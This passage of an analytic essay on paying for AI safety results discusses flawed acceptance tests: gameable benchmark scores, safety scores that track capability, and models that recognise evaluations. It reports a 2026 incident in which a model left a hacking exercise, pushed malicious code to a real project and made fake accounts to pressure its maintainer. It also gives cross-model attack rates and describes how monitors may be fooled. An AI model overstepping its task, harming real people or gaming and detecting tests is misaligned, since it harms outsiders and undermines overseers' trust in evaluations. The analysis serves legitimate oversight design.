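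It predicted that these bounties would help less than bug bounties help ordinary software, because AI faults are harder to repair quickly. It also warned that as models become more capable, paying the public to draw out dangerous behaviour could cause harm. A funder can limit that danger by admitting only vetted participants, as OpenAI did for its biology questions, but this loses some of the openness that makes pull funding attractive.

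## Testing a safety result and timing the payment

An acceptance test is the agreed procedure for deciding whether a delivered result meets the specification and qualifies for payment. The pneumococcal pilot could rely on the WHO's existing procedure for examining vaccines. AI safety has no equivalent, and a supplier can pass many of the available tests without making any system safer.

### Scores that an empty result can reach

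According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, because people look for the easiest way to raise it. On R-Judge, a benchmark of how well AI models spot danger, the easiest way takes almost no effort. The benchmark contains 571 records of AI agents at work, and the model must label each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct.

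Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated the score of a program that labels every record unsafe. It catches all the unsafe records, and 52.7% of its labels are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe:

F1 = (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored less than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A funder that promised money for a score of 0.65 would have to pay for a program that prints the same word every time. Using the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records as the score removes the problem, because the program then gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. Statisticians already knew about this weakness of F1, but weaknesses that nobody looks for until money is on offer are a greater risk to a buyer.

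The system under test may also find a loophole by itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited loopholes slightly more often when they put more effort into reasoning, though the size of the effect varied between models. An honest supplier could therefore unknowingly submit a system that games the test.

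### Safety scores that rise with general capability

A developer might also collect a safety reward for progress it would have made anyway. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A summary of that work, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, put the share at around half of the benchmarks examined.

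Wang and colleagues found the same problem in newer models, but it depended on the scoring formula. On R-Judge, the ranking of models by F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with their ranking on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a funder who paid for F1 scores would mostly be paying for knowledge. The correlation was only 0.16 when Wang and colleagues ranked the models by the share of safe records each one recognised as safe.

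A model can also look safe because it is weak. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be judged less safe than the much older GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. Among 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, the small Llama-3.1-8B completed the least of the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark. But on another benchmark, R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe, the lowest share of any model. A funder would have ranked it first or last depending on which benchmark the contract used.

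One solution is to pay only for safety improvements beyond what a model's capability predicts. If earlier models gained four points on a safety test for every ten they gained on a knowledge test, the developer of a model that gains ten points on knowledge and six on safety is paid for two. The prediction needs data from many models. Wang and colleagues at first found a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished when they compared 18.

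*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research and accepts that safety work is hard to tell apart from capability work. Arbel expects little abuse, because AI companies already have strong reasons to invest in capability and would gain little from diverting a modest safety subsidy to it. This is a fair defence of paying for research, but it doesn't apply to paying for scores, because a company can collect that reward without diverting anything, simply by releasing its next model.

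Companies seem to put little weight on public benchmarks. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), benchmark developers in industry said their employers needed safety evaluations for important decisions, but the evaluations they described did not include published benchmarks.

### Models that recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

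It is less clear that models act on this ability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. A funder whose evaluator did the same would have no basis for deciding whether to pay.

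#### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with exercises that required it to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, and described the people it was attacking as "personas".

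AISI's researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common this behaviour was. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for eight models.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
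| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |

Anthropic's newer models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at spotting the test. A funder that had offered a reward for a rate below 1% would now owe money for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without knowing whether they behave better. It would also owe money for GPT-5.5, which mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too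 difficult.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, and the original incident supports this because Mythos 5 had called real people simulated. A contract should therefore count an attack as a failure whatever the model says about its surroundings.

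A safety test needs to observe what a model does, not just ask what it would do. AISI replayed the incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack would harm somebody and was out of bounds, so it would have passed a questionnaire. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 runs out of 25.

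### Results that lapse with the next model

A vaccine that meets its specification this year will usually meet it next year, but a safety result for one AI model may not hold for its successor. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra. AISI found the increase before Astra's public release. A reward for GPT-5.5's perfect score would have paid for a result that the next model did not match.

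Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability explains part of the rise, because a model held back only by practical obstacles will attack once it can overcome them. The figures for Astra are harder to interpret because it often thought its surroundings were fake. Even so, a funder should prefer to buy a method, such as a training technique or a monitoring tool, and test it on several models. A score applies to only one model and loses its value when the developer replaces that model.

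### How many payments would go to unsound work

Even a fairly accurate test can send much of the money to unsound work if few submissions are sound. Suppose 5 of 100 submissions are sound, and the test passes 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the others. On average it passes 4.5 sound submissions and 4.75 unsound ones, so just over half of the payments go to unsound work.

Adding a second test with the same accuracy raises the share of passing submissions that are sound to about 94% if the two tests' errors are independent. Independence means that an unsound submission that passed the first test is no more likely than other unsound submissions to pass the second. If half of the unsound submissions that pass the first test also pass the second, the share is only about 63%.

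| Test | Sound submissions paid | Unsound submissions paid | Sound share | Cost per sound result at $1 million a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% | $2.06 million |
| Two independent tests | 4.05 | 0.24 | 94% | $1.06 million |
| Two tests, with half the false passes shared | 4.05 | 2.38 | 63% | $1.59 million |

Different safety tests are likely to have the same flaws. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a simulation, two teams that use simulations will both pass it. A second team is most useful when it uses a different method, for example examining the model's internal activity while the first team observes its behaviour.

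The offer also affects how many unsound submissions arrive. With a $1 million payment and a 5% chance of a false pass, an unsound submission is worth $50,000 on average to its sender, and AI tools can produce a plausible paper or program for far less. If 900 more unsound submissions arrived, the single test would pass about 50 unsound submissions in total, and only 8% of the payments would go to sound work. Screening submissions before the test would raise that share. If half of the submissions tested were sound, one test would be enough for 95% of the payments to go to sound work.

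### Remedies and their costs

Keeping the test questions secret stops suppliers from training on them, but suppliers must then trust a test they cannot see, which went badly in the XPRIZE food contest. To build trust, a funder can publish the scoring rules and a practice set, and deposit a coded record of the answers before entries arrive. The funder also needs new questions for each round, because every use of a secret set reveals something about it. Planting backdoors in three models for the Jane Street contest took roughly $40,000 of computing, so at that rate a new set of 20 models would cost about $270,000.

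Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising the style of a test. A buyer could use Li and colleagues' method to measure how easily models identify its test, and rebuild the test until they do little better than guessing. Which model wrote the real-use records explained 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, so the buyer should compare the test with records from the same family of models.

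Paid attackers can look for faults that a fixed set of questions misses. Rehse and colleagues favour such red teaming because a supplier would struggle to prepare for many different attackers. Without a fee as well as a bounty, attackers would ignore submissions that look sound, which are the ones the funder is about to pay for. If each attacker finds 60% of the hidden faults, three working independently miss about 6%, while three with the same tools and training may miss nearly 40% for the same fees. The bounty also has to be large enough that a supplier cannot cheaply pay an attacker to keep quiet.

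In replication, an outside team rebuilds the result from the supplier's description and tests it again. Replicating the 9.25 submissions that pass the first test costs $925,000, at an illustrative $100,000 each. If the replications are as accurate as the first test and independent of it, they prevent about $4.5 million in false payments, or $2.4 million if half of the false passes fool the second team too. Replication is worth the money in both cases, although it also rejects one sound result in ten.

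Replication depends on access, which a supplier or AI company may not want to give. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unedited records. AISI is also sharing them with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate review. The agreement between AISI and Anthropic covered only that incident. A purchase contract would need to settle access before any supplier began work.

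Payment in stages limits how much a funder loses on a project that fails late. Clancy and colleagues add that a team that reaches a milestone can show private investors that it is making progress. But every stage needs its own acceptance test, each test can pass work that should fail, and some suppliers will collect the payments for the easy stages and stop before the hard ones.

A funder can also withhold part of the money until the result has held on later models. If it withholds $400,000 of a $1 million payment and the supplier sees a 50% chance that the result will last, the offer is worth only $800,000 to the supplier. To make it worth $1 million again, the funder has to raise the withheld part to $800,000. This is a good bargain for the funder, which pays the extra $400,000 only if the result lasts. But the supplier may lose the withheld money because an AI company changed its training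 methods, and has to wait a year or more to find out.

### What would buy speed

A purchase scheme for AI safety that took a decade to arrange would have little relevance to the systems in use when it opened. Ten years passed between Kremer's first proposal and the pneumococcal pilot's first supply contracts, while OpenAI's attack rate rose from zero to 32% in two model releases.

Some of the delay is legal and administrative. The Center for Global Development wants a permanent institution, which it calls an AMC bank, to standardise contracts, arrange verification and make payments. This could save each new scheme from starting afresh, but it would not help a supplier that runs out of cash, and the Center accepts that the bank would take time to build.

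Many safety researchers work in small groups. The Alignment Project had raised £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants, so the grants cannot have averaged more than £450,000. A small group cannot pay salaries and computing bills for two years in the hope of a reward. Clancy and colleagues warn that in such cases pull funding can reduce the chance of success, because the extra effort of the teams that take part may not make up for the loss of capable teams that stay out. Delaney also recommends combining push and pull funding for researchers who are too poor or too cautious to chase a prize.

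#### A pure purchase compared with a mix

In a hypothetical example, ten teams could each attempt a project that costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of success. A buyer who pays only for success has to offer $10 million for a team to break even on average, but only four of the teams can afford to wait for the money. If the buyer instead offers $1.5 million up front and $2.5 million on success, the expected payment is still $2 million, and all ten teams can accept.

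| | Pure purchase | Mix |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to each team up front | Nothing | $1.5 million |
| Paid for each success | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Teams taking part | 4 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one success | 59% | 89% |
| Expected payments to teams | $8 million | $20 million |
| Expected payments per success | $10 million | $10 million |

The mix costs more in total because it buys more attempts, but the expected cost of each success is the same. It also makes testing mistakes cheaper, because a failed project that wrongly passes the test collects $2.5 million under the mix instead of $10 million under the pure purchase. The 89% holds only if the projects succeed or fail independently, so it is too high if all ten teams rely on the same idea.

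A team paid up front could take the $1.5 million and work on something else. Computing time is easier to control than cash, because the funder can provide it directly and see how the team uses it. Clancy and colleagues note that researchers who hope for further grants also have a reputation to protect.

#### Test capacity built at risk

In AI safety, the counterpart of at-risk capacity is computing, test facilities and trained evaluators that are ready before anyone knows whether a result will work. Suppose the research takes 12 months, a test facility takes 9 months to build and staff, and testing takes 3. A funder that waits for a promising result before building the facility can make its first payment after 24 months, compared with 15 if it builds during the research.

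The size of the facility also affects how long suppliers wait. Evaluators who can examine 5 submissions a month need 20 months to get through 100, while a group four times as large would take 5 months. A supplier at the end of the longer queue might wait so long that its result no longer applies to current models.

If the facility costs $5 million and all ten teams take part, there is an 11% chance of spending that money and having every project fail. Even then, the money need not be wasted, because the evaluators and computers can test other results, much as the Serum Institute's new capacity could make either of two vaccines. Building test capacity early is therefore safer than building a factory early for a single vaccine.

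Evaluators may be harder to find than computers. *Industrializing a small field* argues that AI safety funders should offer money to established research groups instead of waiting for applications. It cites the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, whose model of a cheating opponent is now common in work on verifying AI agreements. It reports no public sign that any safety funder had offered them money to continue. Recruiting such people to design tests would use their skills even if they never competed for a reward.

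The economists who wanted governments to pay for vaccine factories in advance did not extend their argument to difficult research. In AI safety, their argument supports paying early for computing and test capacity, whose costs a funder can check. Paying up front for the research itself is justified on different grounds, and only for teams that cannot afford to wait for the money.

### A sample contract

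Delaney suggests a prize in AI control, the study of how to supervise an AI system that may be trying to misbehave. The winner would use a weak model to build a monitor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a minimum reliability, while staying within a computing limit. A contract for such a monitor might have the following terms, though the figures are invented.

| Part of the contract | Terms |
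|---|---|
| Specification | A program reads the record of a coding agent's session and flags actions outside the agent's instructions. It must flag at least 90% of sessions that contain an attack and no more than 4 in 10,000 ordinary ones, using at most 5% as much computing as the agent. |
| Test | Two evaluation teams, working separately, each prepare 200 attack sessions and 10,000 ordinary ones in secret. The monitor must pass both sets. Paid attackers then have six weeks to get an attack past it, and the supplier may repair it once. |
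| Who can enter | Anyone, with a $10,000 deposit that the fund returns if the monitor catches at least half of the attacks. |
| Guarantor | A bank holds $20 million in escrow before the offer opens. An independent panel decides whether a monitor has passed, and a supplier can take its decision to binding arbitration. Unspent money returns to the donors after four years. |

The limit on false alarms is strict because attacks are rare. If one session in 10,000 contains an attack, a million sessions contain 100, and the monitor should catch 90 of them. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the company's staff would also check about 10,000 innocent sessions, compared with 400 at the contract's limit. The limit also rules out a monitor that flags everything, which would score well on R-Judge.

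The result depends partly on luck. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 10 in 10,000 sessions would still pass one team's set about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 2 in 10,000 would pass about 95% of the time. Suppliers would therefore aim for a rate well below the limit.

| When the fund pays | Payment | Maximum total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $400,000 in computing and salaries for each of ten selected teams | 4 |
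| At the start | Test facilities, evaluators and paid attackers | 5 |
| After about six months | $200,000 for each selected team whose monitor catches 70% of attacks in a practice set, if it publishes the ones it missed | 2 |
| On acceptance | $2 million for each of the first three monitors that pass | 6 |
| One year after acceptance | $1 million for each of those monitors that still meets the specification on agents built from newer models | 3 |

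The fund would spend $9 million of its $20 million whether or not any monitor worked. The World Bank held the donors' money for the pneumococcal pilot, but the Center for Global Development points out that many smaller schemes, and those outside the development banks' remit, have no similar institution to hold theirs. An ordinary escrow account should be enough for $20 million.

Disputes would probably begin with the ordinary sessions. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so some sessions that the evaluators considered ordinary would contain misbehaviour they had missed. A good monitor would flag it, and five such flags, if counted as false alarms, would be enough for the monitor to fail. The panel would have to examine every alarm before counting it as false, which takes time and skilled people.

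The last payment depends on AI companies giving the evaluators access to their newer models. If the companies refuse, the supplier loses $1 million through no fault of its own. The contract could require the fund to pay anyway, but then the fund would be paying for a result nobody had checked. The contract also does not require any company to use a monitor that has passed, and it includes no copayment that would show whether any company wants one.

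The most likely failure is that both evaluation teams overlook the same kind of attack, because they would study the same published incidents and use the same few models to write their attack sessions. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident inside the company, because Mythos 5's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Evaluators who know about that faulty reasoning can test for it, but a future model may justify its actions in a way they haven't seen. If the accepted monitors failed against such a new justification a year later, the fund would keep the last $3 million but would already have paid the suppliers $6 million on acceptance.
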